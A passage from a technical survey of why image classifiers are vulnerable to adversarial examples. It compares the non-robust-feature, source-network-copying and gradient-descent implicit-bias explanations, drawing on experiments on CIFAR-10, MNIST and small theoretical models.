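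If $p = 1$, the bound disappears, because a classifier can then achieve perfect standard and robust accuracy using $x_1$ alone. The theorem therefore explains the use of non-robust features only if the robust ones predict the label imperfectly, and it does not establish whether that is true of real images.

A further theorem covers linear classifiers trained on this distribution with the hinge loss, which is zero once the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. For $p \le 0.975$ and $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$, standard training produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak coordinates, and its clean and robust accuracy are both $p$.

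The proof compares two losses for weight vectors of length 1. If the pooled weak coordinates have a weight below $1/\sqrt{2}$, the mistakes of $x_1$ add at least $0.016(1-p)$ to the loss, or 0.0008 at $p = 0.95$. Using only the weak coordinates gives a loss below 0.0004. The mistakes of $x_1$ therefore make the first loss larger than the second. With $p = 1$, the classifier that uses $x_1$ alone would have a hinge loss of exactly zero, and moving any weight to the weak coordinates would raise it slightly. By contrast, the simpler loss in the earlier toy case was still lowest for a mixture when the robust feature was perfect. So if robust features are good enough by themselves, knowing that the loss doesn't depend on robustness isn't enough to determine which features a network will use.

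Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. The researchers then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. When they used few pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

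Ilyas and colleagues made a similar change to CIFAR-10 by rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images gave 21.85% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, compared with 0% on the originals. Both experiments changed only the available features and kept the training method the same, which is good evidence that the data contributes to the lack of robustness.

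The weights on weak pixels are less conclusive on their own. In a sample of $N$ examples, a feature with no real connection to the label will still have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and standard training uses that too. For two CIFAR-10 classes, with 10,000 training images, this chance correlation is about 0.01. That is smaller than the 0.054 in the example above, but a feature with a true correlation of 0.01 would be hard to tell from noise.

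### The adversary's distance and the data's distance

The strong and weak coordinates were put into that model by hand. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general case, in which each class is a normal distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The classes have opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely the data varies in each direction. Standard training here means estimating the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, and the classifier then predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It measures differences between inputs by the *Mahalanobis distance*, which scales a change in each direction by the data's standard deviation in that direction. A small step in a direction where the data hardly varies is therefore large in Mahalanobis distance. The adversary's budget limits the Euclidean length of the step, and this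 limit is the same in every direction.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the mismatch. Suppose the first coordinate has mean $y$ and variance 1, and the second has mean $0.1y$ and variance 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. The second coordinate separates the classes better because its class means are two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. The classifier's weights are $1$ and $0.1/0.0025 = 40$. A perturbation of length 0.18 along the second coordinate moves a point 3.6 standard deviations, nearly the distance between the two class means.

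When the learned parameters equal the true ones, Ilyas and colleagues can state the damage exactly. They let the adversary make any perturbation but charge for its size at a rate $C$, where $C$ is at least one over the smallest variance. The attack then raises the loss by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $d$ is now the number of coordinates. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, so that the two distances agree up to scale. With $C = 2$ and two variances of 1, the increase is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, it is about 36, nearly all of it from the direction with less variation.

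Robust training leaves the learned mean unchanged but enlarges the learned covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. (The proof uses a slightly relaxed problem that limits the average size of the perturbations, which matches the original problem more and more closely as the dimension grows.) The added term $\frac{1}{\lambda}I$ is the same in every direction, so it matters most where the true variance is small. In the example, a typical perturbation length of 0.18 corresponds to $1/\lambda = 0.04$. The learned variance of the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.08, while that of the second rises from 0.0025 to 0.051, about twenty times its true value. The classifier therefore treats the second coordinate as much noisier than it is, and gives it less weight:

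| Training | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 0.93 and 1.95 | 88.6% | 78.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues use the same result to explain an observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels tends to look like a recognisable object for a robust network, but looks like noise for a standard one. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for the least favourable choice of class means, robust training brings the direction of the gradient closer to that of the line between the means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from about 83 to 59 degrees.

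In this model, standard training correctly recovers the true distribution. The classifier is vulnerable because people measure changes to its inputs with a distance that doesn't match how the data varies. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since people choose the distance according to which changes they think should not matter. They see adversarial training as a way to impose that choice on the classifier. But the model is built on the assumption that the classes differ along some directions in which the data varies little, so it is not evidence that photographs have such directions.

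### What non-robust features look like in images

Goh looked for directions that were both non-robust and predictive in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. He took the singular vectors of the data, a set of uncorrelated directions in pixel space, and treated each as a linear feature. Against an $\ell_2$ adversary, the penalty in his formula for robust usefulness becomes $\varepsilon/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ measures how much the images vary along direction $i$. The high-frequency directions, in which brightness changes rapidly from pixel to pixel, were less robust and also less useful. No single direction was both non-robust and clearly predictive.

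He could still build a useful non-robust feature by adding together all the directions below a chosen level of robustness, each with the sign of its correlation with the label. This works because their usefulness accumulates. If $k$ uncorrelated features have the same correlation $u$ with the label and the same variation $\lambda$, their sum has a correlation of $\sqrt{k}\,u$, while its penalty is still $\varepsilon/\lambda$. A hundred such features with a correlation of 0.05 would combine into one with a correlation of 0.5 that is as fragile as each of them. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has the same mechanism, but here the directions come from real photographs.

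Networks can extract even more from fine detail. One experiment trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after an extreme high-pass filter had removed all but the highest frequencies. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, but the networks reached 50% accuracy on a thousand classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding as a complement to their own. It supports their view well because the experiment used no adversarial attack and no source network. The patterns were in the original photographs, and they predict the label on new ones.

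The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on unfiltered images uses this information. Adding a faint wave pattern of a single frequency to every test image gives a partial answer. A network with standard training is robust to low-frequency patterns but fragile to middle- and high-frequency ones. It is therefore sensitive to fine detail, although a network could also be sensitive to detail that doesn't help it classify images.

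Adversarial training makes models more tolerant of middle- and high-frequency perturbations but less tolerant of low-frequency ones. On images with simulated fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. This fits the idea that a feature is robust only relative to a chosen set of perturbations.

### The dispute over the definition

Even if images contain useful non-robust features, the formal definition may not pick out the right ones. To illustrate Goh's objection about mixtures, suppose $r$ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the adversary can move it by only 0.1, while $g$ has no correlation with the label and the adversary can move it by 10. The mixture $0.99r + 0.14g$ has a correlation of about 0.79, which the adversary can lower to about $-0.6$ by changing $g$. The mixture therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature,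 even though all of its correlation with the label comes from the robust feature $r$.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that networks trained on the shifted-label set would then fail on clean images. The averaging classifier from the earlier illustration can be used to check this. Let $r = y$, let $g$ be symmetric noise that is independent of $y$, and let the attack push $g$ by an amount $c$ towards the shifted label $t = -y$ without changing $r$. The classifier learns a weight of $-1$ for $r$ and $c$ for $g$. On a clean input its score is

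$$-y + c\,g$$

Since $g$ is unrelated to the label, this score favours the true class less than half of the time, however large $c$ is, and a stronger attack only brings the classifier's accuracy closer to chance.

The real networks did far better than guessing, so the reply refutes the claim that *all* useful non-robust features are mixtures. Mixtures could still be common, because a standard network could use many of them alongside a smaller number of genuine non-robust features and produce the same result. The definition also still includes mixtures. Engstrom and colleagues concede this and leave a more precise definition to future work.

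Nakkiran's more radical objection is that the definition is vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Ordinary image files, for example, store brightness in whole steps. Given a robust feature $f$, we can define $f'$ to equal $f$ when every pixel value is a whole step and $-f$ otherwise. On real images, whatever they show, $f'$ is exactly as useful as $f$, but an adversary can reverse it by moving one pixel by half a step.

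He also describes a dataset that a good definition should distinguish from CIFAR-10. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier separates black from white and withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9, so no direction in the data is inherently fragile. Yet after a ResNet-18 was trained to fit nearly all 10,000 noisy labels, perturbations of 0.01 could change its predictions on almost every test image. Under the formal definition, this dataset has useful non-robust features, as CIFAR-10 does, so the definition can't explain the difference between them. Engstrom and colleagues respond that networks trained on this data stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting, which supports their view that the dataset matters but doesn't address the objection that the definition is vacuous.

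The obvious fix is to count only features that networks actually learn. That excludes $f'$, which ordinary training would not find. But it weakens the original claim, because whether something is a non-robust feature then depends on the network and its training as well as the data.

Crawford and colleagues propose a practical test for whether an attack has changed "data features", meaning features that are statistically correlated with the data distribution. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting parameters, and check whether the attack also changes those networks' average output. For a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10, they looked for attacks that fooled the original network but changed the others' average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. These made up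 39.6% of successful attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255.

At the usual budget, then, nearly all successful attacks exploit something that separately trained networks share. But the data may not be its source, because the five networks also have the same architecture and training procedure, and either could give them the same weaknesses.

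## The view that the result reflects the source network

Every perturbation in the relabelled sets was computed from a source network, so the sets contain information about both that network and the photographs, and a new network could learn from either. Two August 2019 responses to Ilyas and colleagues addressed this possibility. Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples are defects of a single network and don't reflect the data. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network copies the source network, and that adversarial perturbations are only one way to pass on what the source has learned.

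### An attack that fools only one network

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a photograph of a dog as an airplane. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient towards "airplane" may make the picture slightly bluer. That change would also push other networks trained on the same classes towards "airplane". But the gradient may have another part that affects only this network. Ordinary PGD follows both parts, and Nakkiran designed an attack to follow only the second.

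He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, $f$, and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting parameters. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and target $t$, his attack uses PGD steps to lower

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term falls as $f$'s prediction moves towards the target class. The second stays low only while the ten other networks still predict the true label. Making the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, while moving in a direction that affects only $f$ would lower the first without raising the second. The ten networks have presumably fitted their training images closely, so the second term should have little influence until the attack begins to change their predictions.

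Nakkiran then measured how often the attacked images also made a freshly trained ResNet-18, which was not one of the ten, predict the target class. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded against $f$ on 99.6% of images and against the new network on 52.1%. His attack succeeded against $f$ on 98.6% of images but against the new network on only 0.8%. That is close to no transfer, because a network with 95% accuracy on clean images and errors spread evenly over the nine other classes would predict any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time without an attack.

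He built a shifted-label set with each attack and trained a new network on each set. The $\ell_2$ budget was 2.5, five times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Attack used to build the set | Transfer to a new network | Answers matching the true label | Answers matching the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
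| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |

When the perturbations did not transfer, the new network learned the shifted robust rule and almost never gave the true label. So an adversarial example can fool its source network without containing anything that helps another network classify ordinary images. Such examples are also easy to find, since the attack succeeded on nearly every image within the usual budget. (That doesn't mean ordinary PGD relies on them. The test by Crawford and colleagues suggests that at 8/255 it rarely exploits flaws of one network alone.)

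Engstrom and colleagues, who accept that some adversarial examples come from flaws, saw this result as support for their own view. The original paper had compared several architectures, and those that learned more from the shifted-label set were also easier to fool with attacks computed on the source network. Nakkiran's non-transferable set fits the same trend. Across his four sets, accuracy on the true labels also rises with transfer. This would make sense if transfer and learning both depend on patterns that separately trained networks respond to.

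However, as in the test by Crawford and colleagues, those shared patterns might not come from the data, because all the networks were ResNet-18s trained in the same way.

Engstrom and colleagues also argued against the idea that PGD perturbations are mostly defects with a few useful features mixed in. If that were so, they said, a network trained on the shifted-label set would still rely mainly on robust features and give mostly shifted labels, but their network gave the true label more often. In Nakkiran's ordinary $\ell_\infty$ replication, the network gave the shifted label more often. Even in his $\ell_2$ replication, the true label had only a narrow lead, despite the much larger perturbation budget. The argument therefore holds for the original set but not for every set built with PGD.

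Still, that replication's 23.7% accuracy on the true labels is hard to explain if PGD only exploits defects. The two attacks used the same budget, source architecture and shifted labels, yet the network trained on the non-transferable set gave the true label only 2.5% of the time. Something in the ordinary perturbations must have helped the network trained on them classify new photographs.

### How wrong labels can make a network fragile

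Nakkiran's black and white images illustrate how a defect can arise even when a robust direction separates the classes perfectly, except for the mislabeled images. White pixels have values near $1$ and black pixels have values near $-1$, with random noise of up to 0.1 either way. Two white images therefore differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, but one in ten white images is labeled "black". To fit all the labels, a network has to give opposite answers to nearly identical images.

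For images of CIFAR-10 size, the Euclidean distance between a white image and a black one is typically about 111, while the distance between two white images is only about 4.5. The network's output could change gradually over the longer distance if there were no wrong labels, but to fit wrong labels it has to change sign over a distance about 25 times shorter, so small perturbations can have large effects.

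Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without pixel noise, all the white images would be identical and no network could give some of them a different label. Without label noise, a smooth boundary halfway between black and white would fit all the data. The timing also fits this explanation, since the network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile only as it fit the wrong labels.

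This shows that overfitting alone can produce adversarial examples, but it probably doesn't show that overfitting produces most of them on CIFAR-10. Networks trained in the standard way on the robustified set had some robustness. That set has the same labels as the original images, including any wrong ones, so wrong labels can't explain why these networks were more robust than networks trained on the original images.

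### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace changed only the labels, not the images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it classify all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong answers as their labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabeled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

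This set contained no perturbations and no correct labels, but its labels still carried information because a network's mistakes follow from the rule it uses. Suppose images have two clues to their class, $a$ and $b$. Each is $1$ or $-1$ and matches the true label $y$ in 80% of images, independently of the other. The source network uses only $a$, so it misclassifies exactly the images where $a = -y$, and Wallace's procedure labels those images $a$. In the resulting set, $a$ matches the label every time and $b$ matches it only 20% of the time. A new network that learns to follow $a$ will be right on 80% of ordinary images, just like the source.

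Wallace describes this as an indirect form of *distillation*, in which one network trains on the outputs of another and comes to behave like it. Distillation usually uses all of a network's outputs, right and wrong, but his experiment shows that training on only the wrong ones can be enough.

In a second experiment, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 99.1% accuracy. He then applied it to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The network could output only digits, so it labelled a dress, for example, as an "8". A new network trained on only these pictures and labels reached 91.04% accuracy on handwritten digits. This rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures to have the same average brightness and contrast as the digits.

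The clothing pictures contain no information about which shapes people call "8", so the second network could only have learned this from the first network's labels. This is much clearer evidence of copying than the CIFAR-10 experiment, where a cat that the network calls a dog may look a little like a dog.

Wallace concluded that the original relabelled sets are a special case of learning from a network's errors, but information from the source network enters his training sets differently. In his experiments, it enters through the labels, because the images are independent of the network. In the random-label and shifted-label sets, a random draw or a fixed rule chooses the labels, so any information from the source has to be in the perturbed pixels.

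His two-dimensional example is closer to the original procedure. He drew 32 random points, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to fit them all. He then perturbed the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate until the network's answers changed, and trained a second network on the perturbed points with the wrong labels. It classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would do that well only about once in a hundred tries, so the second network probably copied something from the first, but a single run with 32 points is weak evidence.

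The labels in this example were random from the start, so there was no general pattern to learn. The second network recovered part of what the first had memorised. It would do no better than guessing on new points with new random labels, however well it copied the first.

### Whether copying explains the original result

The replies from Engstrom and colleagues depend on this difference between the source network's training points and new ones. They agree that the new network acquires features from the source, and say that this restates their own hypothesis. But, as in their argument against overfitting, copied features help on the test images only if they are useful on new photographs. In the example with two clues, if $a$ matched the label in only half of new images, the copied feature would be right half of the time.

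They also point out that learning from the relabelled sets works when the new network has a different architecture from the source. The new network has no parameters that correspond to the source's, which rules out the most literal kind of copying. Anything it picks up from the source must be something both networks can compute from an image. But image networks with different architectures still have much in common, including the use of small filters applied across the whole image.

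In another version of the copying argument, enough examples labelled consistently with a classifier will determine that classifier, whether or not it has learned anything useful. This is plausible for a linear classifier, which has only one weight per input value. Deep networks are much more flexible and can fit random labels on an entire training set, so two of them can agree on 50,000 images and disagree elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues cite a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

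Nakkiran's set tests this view more directly. Its labels match the source network's predictions on about 99% of the images, as do the labels in the ordinary PGD set. If this agreement were enough to teach a new network to behave like the source on clean images, both sets would do so, but only the PGD set does to any extent. The new networks therefore copy something that other networks can also learn, rather than a flaw peculiar to the source.

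Wallace's argument therefore doesn't remove the evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features, but copying limits what a new network's accuracy measures. The relabelled sets can pass on only features the source network has already learned, and the attack makes those features point strongly to the training label. A new network's success shows that it can learn the features in that form, but not whether it would have learned them from ordinary photographs or how much it would have relied on them there.

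### How a perturbation can carry the training data

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki derived mathematically what one network can learn from another's perturbations. Their first paper, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, considers two classes and a network with one layer of hidden units. The output weights are fixed, the hidden units have no constant terms, and training continues indefinitely with very small steps. The training images must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that for any two different images $x_n$ and $x_k$, the inner product $\langle x_n, x_k\rangle$ (the sum of the products of matching pixel values) is close to zero.

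Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues gives the trained network's answer for an input $z$ as the sign of

$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are all positive. The network in effect compares $z$ with every training image and adds up the results, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

Since $F$ is linear, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation always lies along the same line. For an image with target $t_n$, equal to $1$ or $-1$, it is

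$$\delta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n \frac{q}{\|q\|}, \qquad q = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k$$

The vector $q$ is the weighted sum of all the images in one class minus the weighted sum of those in the other. So a single perturbation is built from the whole training set, even though it may look like noise.

The new network trains on the perturbed images $x_n + \delta_n$ with labels $t_n$. If these images are also nearly orthogonal, Frei and colleagues' theorem applies again with new positive weights $\lambda'_n$. The new network's answer is then the sign of

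$$\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \Big\langle x_n + \varepsilon t_n \frac{q}{\|q\|},\, z\Big\rangle = \sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle + \frac{\varepsilon \sum_n \lambda'_n}{\|q\|}\, F(z)$$

The first term on the right is what the new network learns from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second is the source network's function $F$ multiplied by a positive number. This second term doesn't depend on how the targets were chosen, because each target appears twice, once in the perturbation and once as the label, and $t_n^2 = 1$. Every perturbed image therefore pushes the new network towards the source network's outputs.

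With random targets, the contributions to the first term tend to cancel, while those to the second add up. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all the training images, when both terms are divided by $\sum_n \lambda'_n$, the first grows no faster than $d/N$ and the second grows like $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. With enough images, the second term is therefore larger. The proof assumes that the contributions to $F(z)$ don't largely cancel each other. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images, where those images' wrong labels can dominate.

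The shifted-label set is harder to explain in this way. With two classes, the shifted label is always the opposite one, $t_n = -y_n$, and the first term works consistently against the second. In the simplest case the images are exactly orthogonal, all have length $R$, and are evenly divided between the classes. The weights are then equal, and the new network's function is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{R\sqrt{N}} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\sum_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

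The new network gives the same answers as the source if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $R/\sqrt{N}$, and the opposite answers if it is smaller. This threshold is also exactly the perturbation size needed to fool the source on one of its training images. But the theorem's condition on the perturbed images keeps $\varepsilon$ below the threshold, so the new network learns the shifted rule wherever the theorem applies. The main theorem therefore explains learning with random labels. Kumano and colleagues discuss opposite labels separately, with the extra assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

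The orthogonality condition also can't hold for CIFAR-10. It requires the training images to be linearly independent, so there can't be more images than there are values in each image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but two classes alone have 10,000 training images.

### Perturbations added to noise

Kumano and colleagues tested the idea on networks that the theorem doesn't cover. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and $\ell_2$ perturbations, they obtained 77.1% accuracy from random targets, which excluded the true class, and 42.8% from shifted ones. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the figures were 77.2% and 51.5%. The 51.5% is more than double the 23.7% in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ replication, so the $\ell_\infty$ norm does not by itself make the shifted robust rule win.

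They also added perturbations to images of pure random noise, which have no visible content. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee in this case. With enough input values and enough noise images, the new network should agree with the source on any input with very high probability, and should classify the source's training images perfectly without having seen them.

An artificial example confirmed this, using a source network trained on random vectors with random labels. A new network trained on 10,000 other random vectors, each with a perturbation from the source network, then classified the source network's training data. It was right 63% of the time when the vectors had 100 values and 99% when they had 10,000. Networks trained on the same kind of random vectors without perturbations were right about 50% of the time.

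Kumano and colleagues take such results as evidence that perturbations contain class features. But random labels have no useful features, robust or not, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. As in Wallace's example with 32 points, the new network recovered what the source had memorised. The theory therefore explains how perturbations pass on a network's training data, whether or not that data contains a general pattern. The class feature in these formulas is a weighted difference between the images of two classes, and Kumano and colleagues leave open whether it is robust.

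On real datasets, learning from perturbed noise was much weaker. Accuracy was between 28% and 33% on MNIST, depending on the kind of perturbation, and between 26% and 30% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was about 10%, the same as guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too different from natural images for the network to learn features that work on both. If so, learning from perturbations on CIFAR-10 requires adding them to real photographs, even when the visible content of those photographs contradicts the labels.

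### Wide networks and arbitrary data

The second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drops the orthogonality condition. It allows any data distribution, perturbation budget and length of training, and it uses an ordinary gradient step as the attack, but it requires a very wide hidden layer. The hidden units then change so little during training that almost none switch between active and inactive on a given input. This is known as *lazy training*, and it makes the network nearly linear in its parameters.

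The perturbation for an image $x_n$ again turns out to be a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder. For the simplest loss, it points in the direction of

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the training time and $\xi_n$ is the remainder. The factor $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is always positive and is larger when the two images are more similar, so perturbations for different images are no longer all parallel. The remainder matters less as training time and the number of input values increase.

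For random targets, the new network gives the same answer as the source on an input $z$ if three conditions hold:

- an approximation to the source network's score for $z$ is far enough from zero;
- the corresponding approximation for the new network is also far enough from zero;
- the two approximations have the same sign.

More input values consistently make the first two conditions easier to meet. A larger budget, more training images and longer training also help, but none of these is enough alone. The third condition holds if $z$ is consistently similar to the images in one class and dissimilar to those in the other. It can fail if $z$ resembles about half of the images in each class. So the two networks agree on inputs that both classify clearly, but not necessarily on every input.

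The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, which is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 images, before accounting for training time and other factors. A much smaller width may be enough in practice. In an experiment with two normal distributions in 100 dimensions, a network with 100 hidden units trained only on perturbations classified the original data well. A more serious gap is that real networks are deep. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves, while a deep network builds more complex features out of them.

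### A linear classifier on Gaussian data

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives a reason to be careful about such simplified models. It studies adversarial training rather than a relabelled set, but the training data look mislabelled in a similar way. Each input value is normally distributed around $\mu y$, with $\mu > 0$, and the adversary can move it by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the adversary can move each class's average input to the other class's side.

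For a linear classifier with the loss $-y\,\theta^\top x$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each weight, on average, by

$$\eta\left(\mu - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta_j)\right)$$

A positive weight, which is the correct kind here, falls by $\eta(\varepsilon - \mu)$ per step. A negative weight rises by $\eta(\varepsilon + \mu)$, which is more. The weight therefore keeps crossing zero but spends more of its time above it, a share of about

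$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu}{2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the weight is positive in five steps out of six. With $\varepsilon = 20$, it is positive in only 52.5% of steps, so training is still slightly more likely to end with a positive weight than a negative one. When Hayes used 100 input values and a budget of four times $\mu$, the classifier reached perfect accuracy on clean test data after about ten passes through the training set.

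The classifier succeeds because the adversary responds to its current weights at every step. This explanation doesn't apply to a relabelled set, where the perturbations are fixed before training starts. The same adversarial training also failed on real images when Hayes used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, accuracy on clean test images never rose above 10%.

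## The view that gradient descent prefers non-robust solutions

A third view attributes non-robustness to the training algorithm. Many settings of a network's parameters classify every training image correctly, some of them robustly, but gradient descent reaches a fragile one. This view addresses a gap in the earlier evidence. Useful patterns in the photographs explain why non-robust features help a network, and the relabelled sets show that networks can learn them, but neither explains why training would settle on a fragile rule when a robust one fits the data just as well. The evidence for this view is mostly mathematical and comes from small networks and artificial data for which a robust solution provably exists.

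### Margins in a linear classifier

An algorithm's *implicit bias* is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data, even though no term in the loss favors it. The best-understood case is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. If it classifies every training example correctly, its *margin* is the smallest value of $y_i w^\top x_i / \|w\|$, which is the Euclidean distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

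Suppose we train this classifier with the exponential loss, $\sum_i e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}$. Once every example is on the correct side, making $w$ longer always lowers the loss, so $w$ grows forever and only its direction can settle down. Each gradient step adds to $w$ a multiple of

$$\sum_i e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\, y_i x_i$$

If one example has a score of 5 and another a score of 10, the first has about 148 times as much influence on the step. Once $w$ doubles in length, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the boundary turns away from them until the margin is as large as possible. The usual logistic loss behaves the same way because it also falls off exponentially for large scores.

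For a linear classifier and an $\ell_2$ adversary, this bias helps robustness. Earlier work on one such model found that standard and adversarial training lead to the same direction, as Li and Li (2024) point out in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. Such a model can't explain why standard training produces fragile networks.

With an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, standard and adversarial training already differ. Take one positive example whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other hundred coordinates are 0.1, and one negative example that is its exact opposite. The largest Euclidean margin, 1.41, comes from weights proportional to the positive example, but an adversary can fool that classifier by changing every coordinate by about 0.18. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a Euclidean margin of 1 but withstands any change smaller than 1 per coordinate. *Adversarial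 Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses adversarial training for linear classifiers with the logistic loss and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin after the attack. In this example, that direction ignores the hundred weak coordinates for any budget between 0.1 and 1.

### Margins in parameter space

A network with one hidden layer computes

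$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

Each hidden unit $j$ has weights $w_j$, a constant term or *bias* $b_j$, and an output weight $v_j$. The function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU, makes the unit inactive when its input is negative. Multiplying all the parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^2$. Networks with this kind of scaling are *homogeneous*, and a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describes where training takes them. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss to classify every example correctly, the direction of the parameter vector $\theta$ approaches one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, or KKT conditions, of this problem:

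$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

This looks like the linear problem, but here the margin compares the scores with the length of the *parameter* vector. In a linear classifier, the parameters are also the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so short parameters mean a distant boundary. A network's input gradient depends on how many hidden units are active and how their weights combine. (The KKT conditions are also weaker than optimality, and a solution that satisfies them may not be even a local optimum.)

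Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show the difference with two small networks. The training set has $d$ examples, and example $i$ has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half are positive and half negative. Both networks have one hidden unit per example, with output weight $y_j$, and both give every example a score of exactly $1$ or $-1$. With $d = 3072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, they compare as follows:

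| Network | Hidden weights | Biases | $\|\theta\|^2$ | Perturbation needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $2x_j/d$ | $-1$ | 6,148 | at least 27.7 |
| Fragile | $x_j/d$ | $0$ | 3,073 | at most 2.83 |

In the robust network, the negative biases keep each unit's input well below zero on every example except its own, so a small perturbation can affect only one unit. Those biases add to the length of the parameter vector, so a preference for short parameter vectors favours the second network, which has no biases. In that network, each example leaves every unit except its own exactly at the threshold for switching on. An adversary can add a little of each negative example to a positive one. Each of the 1,536 negative units then responds by only 0.0013, but together they lower the score by 2, from $1$ to $-1$.

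### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, if the data meets certain requirements. There are $m$ training points of length $\sqrt{d}$, and each class makes up at least a fixed share $c$ of them. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different points, then

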